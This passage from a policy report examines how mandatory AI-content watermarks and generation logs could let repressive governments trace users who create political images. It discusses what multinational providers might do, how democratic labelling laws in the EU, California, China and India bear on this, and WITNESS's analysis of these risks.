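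A new order also takes effort, because officials have to issue it and engineers have to change the product. Users and journalists therefore have a chance to find out about it, and users have time to switch tools. This advantage shrinks if the order is secret, or if the file format already has an empty field for a user number. Data minimisation therefore protects past speech well, but it protects future speech only until the government orders a change to the system.

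### What a multinational provider should do

A company that offers an AI tool in many countries may receive such an order from a government that jails its critics. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary standard from 2011, companies should respect human rights wherever their users live, even if the state doesn't. But Human Rights Watch expects companies to censor lawful posts in India because they could otherwise lose their legal protection or access to the market.

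A company can begin by asking for the order in writing and offering a mark that shows only that AI was used. If the government is concerned about deception, this mark should address much of that concern. Rejecting the mark would suggest that the government wants to trace people.

If the company stays, it can limit the damage. It can give each file, rather than each user, a random number, delete the log as soon as the law allows, and warn users before they make anything. It can also have a person check each request for data, because an automatic connection to the generation log, like Meta's reported link to India's takedown portal, would let officials identify users almost instantly.

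The company should also confine the number to the country that demanded it. This may not be possible, since Anthropic has no durable way to limit even its text watermark by region. A company that can't confine the number has a strong reason to refuse, because a traceable number applied worldwide would expose people in every country to one government's demand.

Leaving the market also harms users, who lose the service, and many will move to local tools that already add a number and keep a log. But if the law requires both verified accounts and open access to logs, the company can do little to protect its users by staying. Under the UN, OSCE, OAS and ACHPR declaration, companies should not export surveillance technology where there is a significant risk of human rights violations. A tool that secretly numbers political pictures and records who made them comes close to that description, which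 makes the case for leaving strong. People may still be able to reach the foreign version through a VPN, as some in China do with Seedance 2.0.

### Whether democratic mandates make such demands easier

Labelling laws in democracies could make it harder for companies to resist demands from repressive governments. Once a company has built hidden marks for the EU or California, it can't easily claim that they are impossible elsewhere. Repressive governments can also present their own rules as ordinary transparency measures.

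About thirty experts reviewed WITNESS's report on surveillance risks, which sets out seven adversarial scenarios, according to *Reclaiming Trust Together* (WITNESS, 2026). In passages that Techdirt quotes, the report warns that a well-intentioned regulator who mandates C2PA credentials without understanding them may be a more likely near-term danger than a deliberately abusive one, and that both can lead to the same outcome. The scenarios are fictional, so they show how the abuse could work but not how often it happens.

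Democracies also face pressure to use the marks for other purposes. WITNESS's *Our Work on AI* reports that in October 2026, WITNESS and Digital Medusa urged the European Commission not to use C2PA for copyright management, warning of risks to privacy and anonymity. Copyright owners want to know who made or owns a work, and a privacy-preserving label leaves that information out.

China's rules came before the EU's and go further. This is evidence against blaming democratic mandates too much, since a government determined to trace its critics doesn't need a European example to do so.

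The details of a democratic law still matter to a company that wants to resist a repressive government's demands. The EU's guidelines keep information about the creator out of marking, which WITNESS's *Navigating Human Rights in the EU AI Act* also supports. A provider can cite the guidelines to show that a major regulator considers anonymous marks sufficient. California's law is less helpful, because a provider that already numbers its files to comply would only have to start logging who made each one to satisfy a repressive government.

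India's choices may be more influential than either. WITNESS observes that many countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America look to India's internet rules as a model. A government that copied them would require an identifier with no limit on linking it to a user, and its courts might be less willing than India's to suspend rules that go too far.
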